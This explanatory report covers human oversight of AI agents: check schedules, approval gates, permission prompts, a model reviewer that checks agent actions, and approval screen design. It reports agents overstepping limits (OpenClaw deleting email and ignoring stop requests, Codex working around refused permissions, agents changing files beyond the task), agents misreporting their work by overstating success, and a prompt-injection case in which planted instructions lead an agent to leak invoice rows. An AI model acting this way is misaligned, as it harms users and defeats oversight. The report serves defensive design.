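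The simple model can also include a catch rate h, the chance that the reviewer spots the error in a wrong block. A block passes the check if it is right, or if it is wrong and the reviewer misses the error, so its chance of passing is p^L + (1 − p^L)(1 − h). Dividing p^L by the chance of passing gives the chance that a block that passed is right. The table uses the same 12 steps at 95% reliability and assumes that the reviewer never rejects sound work and never returns to an earlier block.

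| The agent stops | Every error caught | 80% of faulty blocks caught | 40% of faulty blocks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| After every step | 505 s, all runs right | 500 s, 88% right | 490 s, 69% right |
| After every 4 steps | 258 s, all right | 247 s, 87% right | 227 s, 68% right |
| After every 6 steps | 245 s, all right | 228 s, 87% right | 201 s, 68% right |
| Only at the end | 278 s, all right | 237 s, 85% right | 184 s, 66% right |

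At a catch rate of 40%, about a third of finished runs are wrong. The expected time is still lower than with a perfect reviewer, because the agent never redoes the mistakes that the reviewer misses. Choosing a schedule to minimise time alone would therefore favour a reviewer who misses mistakes.

More frequent stops barely raise the share of correct runs in this table. At a 40% catch rate, going from one check to twelve adds only three points, because the reviewer still sees each faulty block just once. Raising the catch rate helps much more. If stopping halfway also made the work easier to judge and raised the catch rate from 40% to 80%, the share of correct runs would rise from 66% to 87%. Shorter blocks might raise the catch rate because there is less to take in, but many similar requests might also tire the reviewer. Zhou and colleagues measured time and preference but did not report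 how the catch rate changed.

At each check, the reviewer should compare the result of the whole block with its source. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* found that in 84% of failed software and computer-use runs, the last step looked correct on its own, so a reviewer who saw only the latest screenshot would pass most of them.

A low-effort automatic check can make human checks less frequent. In an example by Zhao and colleagues, 5% of steps are wrong and a full check takes as much effort as two steps. Without other checks, the best interval between full checks is about five steps. Adding an automatic check after every step, which takes a fifth of the effort of a step, passes 1% of wrong steps and rejects 5% of right ones, raises the best interval to 51 steps and reduces the total effort by 22%. The example assumes that the full check is perfect and that the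 automatic check's mistakes are independent.

### Which reliability to use

The reliabilities of 87.5% to 93% came from test runs with agents available in 2025. Agents have improved since then, but people also give them longer tasks. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?*, Huang, Hua and colleagues (2026) tested six current models on difficult command-line tasks, most of which had six segments that built on one another. The models had an average probability of 74% to 88% of passing each segment they reached, and they completed all six in 16% to 47% of runs.

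The best of them, Claude Sonnet 5.5, took about six rounds of commands per segment, so its success rate of 0.88 per segment corresponds to about 98% per round. That is much better than 93% per step, but a run of six segments still fails more often than it succeeds. In the simple model, if each segment takes just under two minutes and each check takes one, the expected time to finish the run is 18 minutes with a check after every two segments and 26 minutes with a check only at the end.

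That calculation assumes that a second attempt is as likely to succeed as the first, which is doubtful for hard work. On 29 of the 90 tasks for which Huang and colleagues have results from all six models, every model failed both of its tries. If the agent fails a block because it lacks a fact or skill, repeating the block wastes time, and the person has to supply what is missing or do that part by hand. In two of Zhou and colleagues' document trials, participants downloaded the file and fixed the errors themselves.

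Errors are also not independent, since one tends to lead to another. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) reports that Qwen3 30B succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks but only 22.2% of tasks about four times as long. If its reliability had stayed constant, it would have succeeded on 33% of the longer tasks. But the ten models in the study averaged 76.3% on short tasks and 50.5% on the longer ones, well above the roughly 34% that the same calculation predicts. An agent's success rate on short tasks is therefore not a safe basis for predicting its reliability on long ones, because the prediction may be too high or too low.

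Clustered errors also make the average error rate a poor input to the simple model. The schedule depends on how often sound work first goes wrong, because the agent has to redo everything after that point anyway. In the computer-use runs in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, a step was wrong 5.3% of the time after a correct step and 58.1% of the time after a wrong one. The model should therefore use 5.3%, which gives a stop every six steps. If both rates held throughout, about 11% of all steps would be wrong, and using that average would give a stop every four steps.

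### Why some actions need a fixed stop

Every schedule so far depends on the agent being able to redo a faulty step and lose only some time, but an agent can't take back an email it has sent. With 12 steps at 99% reliability, the simple model gives a single check at the end. If the last step sends the totals to the accountant, the owner would check them only after the email had gone out.

If the formula includes damage, a 30-second check that catches 80% of errors is worth its time when the chance of an error multiplied by the damage exceeds 37.5 seconds. For an error that happens once in a thousand times, the damage would have to exceed about ten hours of work. But nobody knows the chance of a rare error very precisely, and hours of work are a poor measure of a leaked document or a lost archive. Updating makes this worse, because a long series of harmless emails would lengthen the interval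 between checks until the harmful one went unchecked.

Requiring a stop before every irreversible action is therefore safer, however reliable the agent appears. Zhou and colleagues propose mandatory checkpoints for high-stakes actions as an extension of their model. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends confirmation when the next action is irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues describe how Magentic-UI already requests approval before irreversible actions. Whether an action is irreversible depends partly on whether the software keeps snapshots.

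The software should enforce this stop, because an agent may not realise that it needs one. The safety audit in *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* flagged 65 unsafe actions. Of these, 75% were irreversible, and the agent took 97% without acknowledging any risk. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) combines software-enforced stops for actions named in advance with reviews that arise during the run, for example when the agent asks for help or costs rise unexpectedly.

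Fixed stops work best when there are few of them. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026), which analysed posts by users of the agent OpenClaw, describes one user who had a single rule for outgoing messages, "nothing sends without a human", and otherwise left the agent alone. Another user complained that the agent kept asking permission for things they had already told it to do. Even a well-placed stop gives limited protection, because people approve some harmful actions when asked.

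In the invoice run, the owner could put the last scheduled check just before the email. They would then see the rows, matches and totals together while the agent can still correct them, and would approve the email knowing where its figures came from.

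## Does approving actions one at a time stop the harmful ones?

The stop before the email is an approval gate. When the agent proposes an action, the software pauses the action and looks up a rule. "Allow" lets it run, "never" blocks it, and "ask" leaves the decision to a person. Many agents ask before running most commands, on the assumption that the person will notice a harmful command among the harmless ones. In an experiment with 1,053 people, about six in seven failed to notice the harmful one.

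### How a gate works

A gate is possible because the agent acts on files, mail and money by sending requests to other software, which can refuse them. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a gate built as a separate program between the agent and its tools. The program sorts each tool by its consequences, such as spending money or deleting something, and applies the user's rule for them. If two rules cover the same tool, the stricter one applies. If no rule fits, or the program cannot reliably determine what the tool does, it asks the user.

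The sorting can go wrong. When Yan simulated "never" rules on a set of tools that included many ambiguous ones, the program missed 14% of the tools it should have blocked and blocked 4% of those it should have allowed.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) surveyed 21 agent products and found approval prompts in 15. Most of these ask about single commands, while some ask for approval of a plan, a set of file changes or wider access. Some ask before every action, some ask only when the agent needs something outside its sandbox (a closed-off environment that limits what it can reach), and others ask when a command matches a list of dangerous patterns.

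Many products let users approve a single action or choose "always allow", which saves prompts but gives the agent more freedom each time they choose it. A user who always allows Python scripts has allowed almost anything, including deleting files. Few products show users how far the agent's permissions have grown. If someone has set its limits correctly, a sandbox reduces prompts without gradually expanding those permissions. Wang and colleagues cite a company figure that sandboxing cut prompts in one coding agent by 84%.

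They also treat the popularity of approval prompts and similar controls as large-scale evidence that people provide a reliable check. This evidence is weak because, although popularity shows that companies find prompts worth having, one reason may be that a prompt shifts responsibility to the user whether or not it catches anything.

### An instruction to ask first is not a gate

In February 2026, Summer Yue, a director of AI safety research at Meta, asked the agent OpenClaw to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She told it to do nothing until she approved. This had worked on a small test inbox, but her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, in which the software replaces earlier parts of a long conversation with a summary to make room. The summary left out her instruction, and the agent began deleting her email.

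A screenshot republished by Willison (2026) shows that Yue told the agent three times to stop, but it kept running commands. She could not stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer. She later called her reliance on the small test a "rookie mistake" (Ahmed, 2026, *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*).

Her rule existed only as text in the agent's conversation, so it disappeared with that text. A gate would have paused the first deletion even if the agent had forgotten the rule, because separate software would have looked up the rule each time. A stop button should also work independently of the agent by cutting off its access to its tools, because a message asking the agent to stop works only if the agent complies.

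Users can't always tell whether an agent will ask for approval before it acts. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, tried five commercial agents in May and June 2026. In the Claude chatbot, the setting "Needs approval" sometimes let an action through without asking. Claude once created an email draft this way, and a log showed that the software had marked the action as needing no approval. ChatGPT's agent mode, which controls a remote browser, had no permission settings for that browser that they could find. It opened Gmail without asking, although the ordinary chat mode needed permission. These products change often, so it is worth testing an approval setting with a harmless action, such as sending an email to oneself, before relying on it.

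### What users do with permission prompts

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, traditionally asked users before running commands or changing files. In everyday use, they approve 97% of these prompts, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The company suspects that many users click by reflex. The approval rate alone doesn't prove this, since a perfect reviewer would approve 99% of prompts if one in 100 were harmful.

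Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude shows them, so they are willing to object to some of them. But rejecting a plan may just be the easiest way to ask for a change, so the 39% doesn't measure how often users catch problems. In the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju, people often trusted a plan that could not work.

Other figures suggest less careful review. About 62% of users have at some point turned off permission checks or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system). A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of 290 reports of file damage. In 80 of those 105, the problem was that the user had let the agent act without asking.

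For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a lasting preference. If software turned ten approvals in a row into an "always allow" rule, it could make a tired user's habit permanent.

### One dangerous command among many

To measure how many harmful actions people catch, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research firm for a coding study. They knew that someone was evaluating them, but not which behaviour mattered. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. (Approving it did no damage, because only the text had changed.)

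Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, blocked the command. The share who blocked it was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

Anthropic compared the testers with "auto mode", in which a second AI model reviews actions in place of the user. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that read-only actions and edits inside the project folder run without this review. The model checks most other actions, such as shell commands and web requests, against what the user asked for. It receives the user's messages and the proposed actions but not the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot argue it into a bad decision. If the model blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user for approval.

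Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands (89%). It blocked 800 that testers had approved and missed only six that they had blocked. Requiring approval from both for every command would have stopped 89.6%, barely more than auto mode alone.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the exact figures may not carry over to ordinary work. Anthropic was testing its own product. The testers worked in an environment made for the study, with no files of their own to lose, and Anthropic gives no false rejection rate for the testers. Fatigue may not explain all of the fall from 17% to 5%. Anthropic does not say that it placed the dangerous command at random, so the testers who had already answered 50 prompts when they saw it may have been the ones who clicked fastest from the start.

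A planted command may also be easier for a model to detect than real overreach, which often resembles what the user wanted. In an earlier test, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real cases of overreach. It wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action. For example, a user who asks an agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to let it overwrite the change's history.

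Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. A model judged how harmful each session was and whether the user had asked for the harm. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting rows from a live company database, appeared in 6.3% of manually approved sessions and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model's grades can be wrong. The percentages also describe only flagged sessions. If the safety systems had flagged auto mode sessions about 2.6 times as often as manual ones, the rate of serious harm across all sessions would have been the same for both modes.

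In *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, the software developer Willison (2026) accepts that auto mode is better than constant approval, but points out that it still let 11% of the dangerous commands through. He would rather run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026, but still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems (the live systems that customers or staff depend on) themselves. The results from its testers suggest that such a review must involve more than answering the usual prompts.

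### When users write the rules

People who are bad at answering prompts might do better if they made decisions in advance. Yan tested this by having 113 people who did not work in software supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the tasks they had given it, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass, reading private messages or deleting an old timesheet.

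One group had to approve or deny every action. In another, a model allowed eight actions and referred the other ten to the participant. People in the last group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Actions outside these categories ran automatically.

| Who decided | Overreach blocked | Prompts per person | Average time |
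|---|---|---|---|
| The person, for every action | 59.6% | 18.0 | 142 s |
| A model, then the person | 53.9% | 10.0 | 120 s |
| The person's own rules, then the person | 39.6% | 10.9 | 129 s |

After statistical adjustment, rules that people wrote themselves blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving every action, and 14.5 points less than automatic review. The 14.5-point difference was no longer statistically reliable after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons. The rules group took less time than the group that approved every action, even including the time spent writing rules, but that difference was not statistically reliable either.

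The result for automatic review is weak evidence of how well the model judged the actions, because the model referred all seven overreach actions to participants, who then approved 46% of them. Blocking everything the model referred would have stopped all the overreach, along with three of the eleven actions that participants wanted. So Yan's experiment does not contradict Anthropic's finding that a model can catch more than people do.

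The rules gave weak protection mainly because participants avoided deciding in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, "never" for 16 and "allow" for 10. Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, participants had approved 133 when asked, and the other 15 had run automatically. All the actions that involved private information were overreach, so "never" would have blocked them without blocking any legitimate ones. But participants could not know that when they set the rule, and 23 of 35 chose "ask".

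People who had written rules also approved more of the overreach they were asked about (67%) than people who decided on every action (40%). Yan's data cannot show why, but setting rules may have made people feel protected and so look less closely at the remaining prompts. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so feeling in control was a poor guide to how much overreach they had stopped.

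The experiment was short, and nobody's real money or messages were at stake. The participants who joined later all went into the rules group, but the pattern was similar among those Yan had originally assigned at random. The four categories were also broad. One spending rule had to cover both the airport ride and the lounge pass, so "ask" was a reasonable choice.

Some of the overreach may have been welcome. In the group that decided on every action, 88% let the assistant call the airport to confirm the flight, which was not part of the task but which many travellers might appreciate. Excluding that call from the calculation raises the group's catch rate from 60% to 68%.

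### Why catch rates differ so much

Yan's participants blocked about 60% of overreach when they decided on every action, more than four times the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers blocked. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) found that people approved 55% of unsafe requests shown in a conventional prompt, which puts their blocking rate between the other two.

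Greater expertise cannot explain the gap, since the professional testers did worse than people from outside the software industry. But Yan's prompts were in plain language, and "Read your private messages" is easier to judge than a shell command. Yan's participants had also read that their job was to make decisions "like supervising a new assistant", whereas Anthropic's testers had come for a coding study and the prompts interrupted their work. Finally, Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, while some testers had answered more than 50 before the dangerous one appeared.

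Harmful actions were also much more common in Yan's experiment, at seven in 18 rather than one per session. Psychologists studying tasks such as searching luggage for weapons have found that people miss a target more often when it rarely appears. This is partly because of habituation, which means that people pay less attention to something that repeats without consequence. But rarity can lower the catch rate even if attention never fades, because a sensible reviewer demands more evidence before rejecting an action when harmful ones are rare.

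A small model shows how. Suppose the reviewer gives each prompt a score for how dangerous it looks. Scores for safe prompts follow a bell curve centred on 0, and scores for harmful ones follow a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The reviewer blocks everything above a threshold. If a share π of prompts is harmful, the threshold that produces the fewest mistakes is

threshold = 1 + ½ × ln((1 − π)/π)

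When half the prompts are harmful, the best threshold is 1, and the reviewer catches 84% of harmful prompts while blocking 16% of safe ones. When one prompt in 50 is harmful, the best threshold rises to 2.9. With the same ability to tell safe from harmful, the reviewer now catches 17% of harmful prompts and blocks 0.2% of safe ones.

In the model, a missed harmful action and a needless refusal are equally bad. If a miss is 49 times as bad, the best threshold for one harmful prompt in 50 goes back to 1, and the catch rate returns to 84%. But the reviewer then refuses about eight of the 49 safe actions in every 50, which few people would tolerate for long. Telling reviewers to "be careful" amounts to asking for this lower threshold, and the resulting false alarms undermine the instruction.

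None of these agent experiments varied how often harmful requests appeared while keeping everything else the same. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, in which half of all requests were unsafe, recommends such an experiment and warns that habituation becomes the main risk when violations are rare. Catch rates from studies with many harmful requests are probably higher than reviewers would achieve in everyday use.

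### Which actions still merit a human gate

A human reviewer helps most when the decision depends on something the software doesn't know. Wang and colleagues argue that even a perfect model cannot resolve some ambiguities, because the necessary information is missing from the user's request. If the firm changed accountants last week, the owner may be the only one who knows the old address is wrong. Auto mode's misses were often of this kind, because the model misjudged what the user had agreed to. Judging a command that would erase a whole disk takes no such knowledge, so software can block it without asking anyone.

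The possible damage also has to justify the interruption. The practitioners in the study by Salerno and colleagues set their firmest limits on sensitive data, privileged access, destructive actions and actions outside the task. These are good candidates for a gate, but if the task never requires an action, blocking it is safer than asking, because a distracted user cannot approve it by mistake. Auto mode takes roughly this approach to sending code or secrets to an outside destination. The reviewing model is not supposed to approve it, so a user who wants it must leave auto mode or run the command personally.

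For the 60 invoices, the owner could use these rules:

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read the scans and bank records | Allow | It changes nothing |
| Fill in the spreadsheet | Allow | The owner checks the rows before the email goes out |
| Email the totals to the accountant | Ask | The email is irreversible, and the owner knows who should receive it |
| Email anyone else | Never | The task does not need it |
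| Pay an invoice, or alter a scan or bank record | Never | The task does not need it |

The owner then answers one permission prompt in about 300 steps. This avoids a long series of harmless requests, but the email will still be correct in most months, and after a year the owner may approve it out of habit. If the last check of the spreadsheet comes just before the email, the owner at least has a specific comparison to make before answering.

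The rules will also need exceptions. If the firm hires a second accountant, the owner should add that one address instead of allowing all email. Yan suggests that software could propose such narrow rules after repeated approvals, such as allowing messages to a familiar recipient while still asking about new ones. The user would have to confirm the new rule, and that decision should be more deliberate than the approvals that prompted it.

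## What should a reviewer see before approving an action?

Under the owner's rules, the invoice run has only one permission prompt, for the email to the accountant. Whether that prompt works as a check depends on what it shows. Many prompts show only the next action, but the reason to refuse it may be something the agent did 40 steps earlier.

### Two prompts for the same email

Suppose the owner's request ended, "Email Maria the totals without tax. Totals only, not the individual invoices." The agent has put totals on the first sheet of a file and copied all 60 invoice rows onto a second. A poor prompt might read:

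> The agent wants to use send_email. "I have matched the invoices and prepared the totals for your accountant." Allow? Yes / No / Always allow

The owner has no way to discover the second sheet from this. A better screen would have seven parts.

| Part of the screen | What the owner reads | Error it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's words | "Email Maria the totals without tax. Totals only, not the individual invoices." | The agent forgot or misread the request |
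| The exact action | Send one email to Maria Lind, at the same address as the last 11 reports, with October.xlsx attached (two sheets) | Wrong recipient, file or version |
| Inputs and provenance | Sheet 1 adds up the column "Total including tax" (step 281). Sheet 2 copies all 60 invoice rows (step 284) | A file with an ordinary name holds the wrong material |
| Effect | Maria will receive the supplier, date and amount of every invoice. Open a preview of the email and both sheets | The action does more than its name suggests |
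| Checks | 60 rows for 60 scans: passed. Matched payments equal the bank total: failed, 340 apart | An omission, a wrong sum, or a check that nobody ran |
| Unknown | The scan of invoice 41 is illegible, so its amount is unconfirmed | A gap that would otherwise look like a pass |
| Undo | Impossible after sending. The agent can save a draft instead | A mistake that nobody could repair later |

The owner can now see that the file contains the individual invoices and that its totals include tax. The owner can recognize these as faults only by comparing the file with the original request, which they may not remember precisely an hour later. The recipient is correct, so an owner who checked only the address would miss both faults.

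The best way to show an effect depends on the action. A change to a file is best shown as a diff, which displays exactly what changed. For a database, software can sometimes make the change provisionally and inspect the result before making it permanent. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this automatically. In its example, someone has approved marking invoice 4711 as paid, but a database rule also creates a notification whenever that record changes. The system finds the extra change, which nobody approved, and cancels both changes. An email can't be sent provisionally, so the owner has to rely on a preview of its contents.

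### How permitted steps add up to a forbidden result

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes a similar case, in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an external auditor "summary totals only". Instructions planted in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into report.csv, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The user has permitted the tool and approved the recipient, and the file name is unremarkable. The email is forbidden only because of how the file was made and what the user said at the start. The agent could also make the same request through an honest mistake, without any planted instructions.

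A local violation, such as a transfer to a prohibited recipient, is visible in the request itself, but what the paper calls a cumulative violation is not. Most of Anthropic's testers approved a visibly dangerous command, so people are unlikely to do better when the approval prompt doesn't show the danger.

Harm can also build up through repetition. An agent allowed to make payments of up to 1,000 without approval can make ten payments of 900 without breaking the rule. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) addresses a similar problem in online banking. A bank may skip its strong identity check for a remote payment of up to €30, but only while such payments since the last check stay within a total of €100 or five consecutive payments. An approval screen could likewise show that a payment is the fifth to the same supplier that day, along with the total.

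Counting does not help with the forbidden attachment, so the software has to record what each file was made from. In the system the paper describes, a new file inherits the history of everything the agent read to make it, including inputs the agent copied nothing from. This is deliberately cautious, but the history alone cannot show whether a file is forbidden, because legitimate totals also come from the invoice rows. The record must also show whether the agent added up the rows or copied them.

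The researchers built an approval screen on this record, following four principles. The screen restates the user's intent by quoting the original restriction. It shows the exact tool, file and recipient as the software recorded them, and the software checks again if any of these change. It gives the combined consequence in one statement just above the buttons. In the example, the reviewer reads that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the approved auditor. The screen also links the statement to the recorded events behind it and shows any gaps in the evidence, so the reviewer can check every claim.

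The statement describes the effect without calling it a violation. The reviewer still has to compare the effect with the restriction, but no longer has to find the relevant steps among a dozen others.

### What happened when people used four different screens

The researchers tested this design on 80 volunteers, 20 for each of four interfaces. Each person made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests, for 960 in total. The tasks involved email and calendars, cloud documents, and purchasing, with up to 12 steps before each request.

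One group saw a short description of the action, and a second also saw its exact arguments (details such as the file and recipient). A third saw those details, the user's original restriction and a full chronological log. The fourth saw the same facts as the third, organised by consequence.

| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Benign requests approved | Comprehension | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
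| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Organised by consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts at all. Unsafe approvals fell by 22.5 percentage points when people saw the log instead of the short description, and by another 8.3 points when the researchers reorganised the same facts. The second drop is uncertain, because after statistical adjustment it was 7.9 points, with a 95% interval from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The evidence that reorganising the facts saved time is a little stronger. It saved about five seconds per decision, though the interval for that estimate only just excludes zero.

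Most of the gain seems to come from a better ability to tell unsafe requests from benign ones, rather than from greater suspicion, although people also refused more benign requests as the screens became richer. The bell-curve model used earlier for permission prompts gives a rough estimate. If people with the short description had refused 14.2% of benign requests, as the last group did, they would have caught about 57% of unsafe ones. The last group caught 76%. Their confidence also matched their accuracy better, which is reassuring because an easier-to-read trace can make people more confident when they are wrong.

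The study has other weaknesses. Its volunteers were unpaid and came from social media. The researchers did not register their analysis in advance, so they describe it as exploratory. They also do not say whether they assigned people to the interfaces at random.

Unsafe requests are probably much rarer at work than in this experiment, which affects whether a more detailed screen is worth the time. Suppose 20 of 1,000 requests are unsafe and the rates in the table still hold. A reviewer with the short description would catch 9 of the 20 and refuse 82 safe requests. With the consequence screen, the reviewer would catch 15, refuse 139 safe requests and spend nearly five more hours. The consequence screen could be worthwhile for emails containing client data but not for routine file edits. The owner's single email prompt is a good place for it.

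When a violation depended on a chain of several earlier steps, people approved 7 of 30 unsafe requests with the log and 7 of 30 with the consequence screen. The researchers suspect that one statement is too compressed for a result that passes through several files, and suggest showing the chain as a small diagram or a step-by-step derivation. But people using the consequence screen did about as well on these cases as they did overall. The log group did better on these cases than on the rest, which could be chance with so few decisions.

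### Why the agent should not supply the evidence

An agent that misunderstands its work will probably describe it wrongly too. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) found that 235 of the unfaithful claims it identified (69.3%) overstated success. In one case, an agent raised the default limit on a search from 100 results to 20,000 and told the user to refresh the page to see every finding. The page still requested 100 results at a time, so nothing had changed for the user. A reviewer who checked only that the limit had been edited would have believed the rest of the report.

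Inaccurate reporting is a common form of misbehaviour by agents. Tang and colleagues examined 20,574 sessions with coding agents and found that inaccurate reports by the agent made up 22.58% of the episodes of misalignment, according to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). Most descriptions may be reasonable, since *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions of proposed changes generally agreed in meaning with the code edits. But the search-limit report would probably pass that test too, because it described a real edit and was wrong only about the result.

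The approval screen should use events recorded as they happened by software separate from the agent. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, the recorder captures the agent's actual requests to its tools, with their arguments and effects, and never reads the agent's own account. Zhang and colleagues add that the agent should not define the approved outcome, because it could derive that outcome from its own mistaken action and then find that the two match. The screen can still show the agent's explanation if its source is clearly marked.

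Recorded evidence can be incomplete. A tool might change a file without reporting it, or the agent might use a service that the recorder does not cover. The monitoring software in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* therefore returns "unknown", rather than "allowed" or "violation", when it cannot trace everything the action depends on. Without this third verdict, it would have to treat missing evidence as proof of either safety or harm.

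The volunteers had seen only correct consequence statements, and the researchers tested this monitor separately. It flagged 107 of 120 unsafe requests, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. Of 120 benign requests, it wrongly flagged five and returned "unknown" for two. Removing its record of which files came from which reduced the number of cumulative violations it detected from 69 to 48 out of 80.

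The researchers also let the monitor block both violations and unknowns without asking anyone. They tested two small, older models in 120 runs each. Runs with an unauthorised effect fell from 52 to 6 for one model and from 58 to 7 for the other, and each model completed four fewer benign runs. But when the researchers hid part of the record, blocking every unknown cut the share of benign tasks completed to 76.7%. With the complete record, the two models completed 83% and 88%. The researchers suggest sending unknowns to a person instead and stating what evidence is missing, but they did not test this. For invoice 41, the owner could look at the paper original.

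### What practitioners want to see

Of the 107 practitioners who answered questions about permissions in the study by Salerno and colleagues, 48% said they read requests carefully, 34% said they skim them, 32% said they check the named file and 25% said they focus on the command or title. Careful reading is probably less common than these self-reports suggest. Designers should assume that many people will read only a line or two, which is a good reason to put the action's consequence next to the buttons.

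Most (58%) wanted lasting records of the agent's activity, and almost half (46%) wanted to see more clearly what it had accessed. But 42% said they sometimes skip or cut short their review of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. Software can meet both needs by keeping a full log for later and showing only the relevant events at the moment of approval.

Practitioners also care about whether they can recover from a mistake. Of those surveyed, 69% were less likely to permit deleting files than other actions, but a deleted file can be restored if it has a backup. Salerno and colleagues recommend showing whether the user can reverse an action, and how. "Delete 40 files; the 14:05 snapshot contains all of them" is more useful than a general warning about deletion, provided the software has checked that the snapshot exists.

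Interviewees also complained about agents that stayed within their permissions but went beyond the task. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace to change one project, and it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's introductory notes. A permission check would catch neither case, since the agents had access to everything they changed. A screen showing "14 files changed, 3 outside the project you named" would reveal the problem.

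### Answers other than yes and no

If the owner can only send the file or refuse, a small fault may not seem worth stopping the work. According to Anthropic's developer documentation for Claude, the user can also change the action before it runs, reject it with a reason that Claude sees, suggest an alternative or give a completely new instruction.

The owner could remove the second sheet from the email, or ask the agent to save a draft while it recalculates the totals without tax. Editing is quickest when the correction is obvious, but people can make things worse, as they did when they edited sound plans in the experiment by He, Demartini and Gadiraju. The software should show the action's effect again after an edit. If the owner removed the second sheet, the refreshed screen would show that the first sheet still includes tax.

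The owner could also narrow the permission, letting the agent email this file to Maria once but not send email in general. A lasting permission should be easy to withdraw. When Michael and Roesner tried the desktop agent Claude Cowork in mid-2026, they found no way within the app to revoke its access to a folder during a session. When they reopened old sessions, the agent still had that access.

Asking the agent why it wants to take an action can reveal a misunderstanding, but its answer is not evidence that the action is safe. After Claude created an email draft without asking, Michael and Roesner asked it why, and it replied that it had inferred permission from their request. Such an answer might show the owner that the agent thought Maria needed the invoice rows, but the owner should check the record to find out whether the rows are in the file.

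A refusal can be ambiguous too. One of the practitioners refused several requests from the coding agent Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on. "It worked around what I hadn't allowed it to do," said the interviewee, who could not tell whether the agent had found a legitimate alternative. If the owner refuses to let the agent email the invoice rows, it might put them in a shared folder and send Maria a link.

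Salerno and colleagues therefore want users to be able to reject either a single action or a whole approach. An agent told "Do not send this email" could still share the same data by another route, so a user may need to say "Do not share invoice rows with anyone." The software would have to enforce this broader refusal as a rule on the data, because an agent can forget or reinterpret an instruction. It is unclear how much these extra responses improve decisions, since participants in the four-interface experiment could only approve or deny.

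### Why an approval should lapse when the action changes

Suppose the owner approves the email at 10:00. At 10:05, the agent corrects invoice 23 and saves a new version of the attachment. The recipient and file name are unchanged, but if the old approval still counts, the agent can send a file the owner has never seen.

Other fields already have rules that tie an approval to what the approver saw. Under the European Commission's payment regulation, the payer must see the amount and the payee, and the bank's authentication code is valid only for that amount and payee. According to GitHub's *About protected branches*, software teams can choose a similar rule for pull requests. GitHub then records the diff that the reviewer approved and dismisses the approval if the diff later changes.

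For an email, the software could store a fingerprint, a short code computed from the message, recipient and attachment. Just before sending, it would compute the code again and ask the owner for a new approval if the code had changed.

Circumstances can change after an approval even if the action stays the same. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a company that approves a payment to a supplier and then blocks that supplier. Their system therefore ties each approval to the current state of the task as well as to the action, gives it an expiry time and lets the agent use it only once. If the program crashes after starting to use an approval, the approval still counts as used. Otherwise, the agent might pay an invoice, lose the bank's confirmation and pay again under the same approval.

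The approval must cover every detail that matters. For a batch of payments, the European rule ties the code to the total amount and the list of payees. If an agent moved 500 from one supplier's payment to another's, the total and the list would stay the same, so that rule alone would not invalidate the code. An owner who approves a batch should therefore approve each amount, and the software should check each amount against the approval.

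Strict rules can also produce needless prompts. On GitHub, an approval can lapse because someone merged related work elsewhere, even if the author changed nothing. Asking the owner to review the whole email again after each small correction would encourage them to click through out of habit, which is already a problem with approval gates. A second prompt could instead show what has changed since the last approval, such as "Invoice 23: 7,100 is now 1,700; the total falls by 5,400", with the full screen one click away.

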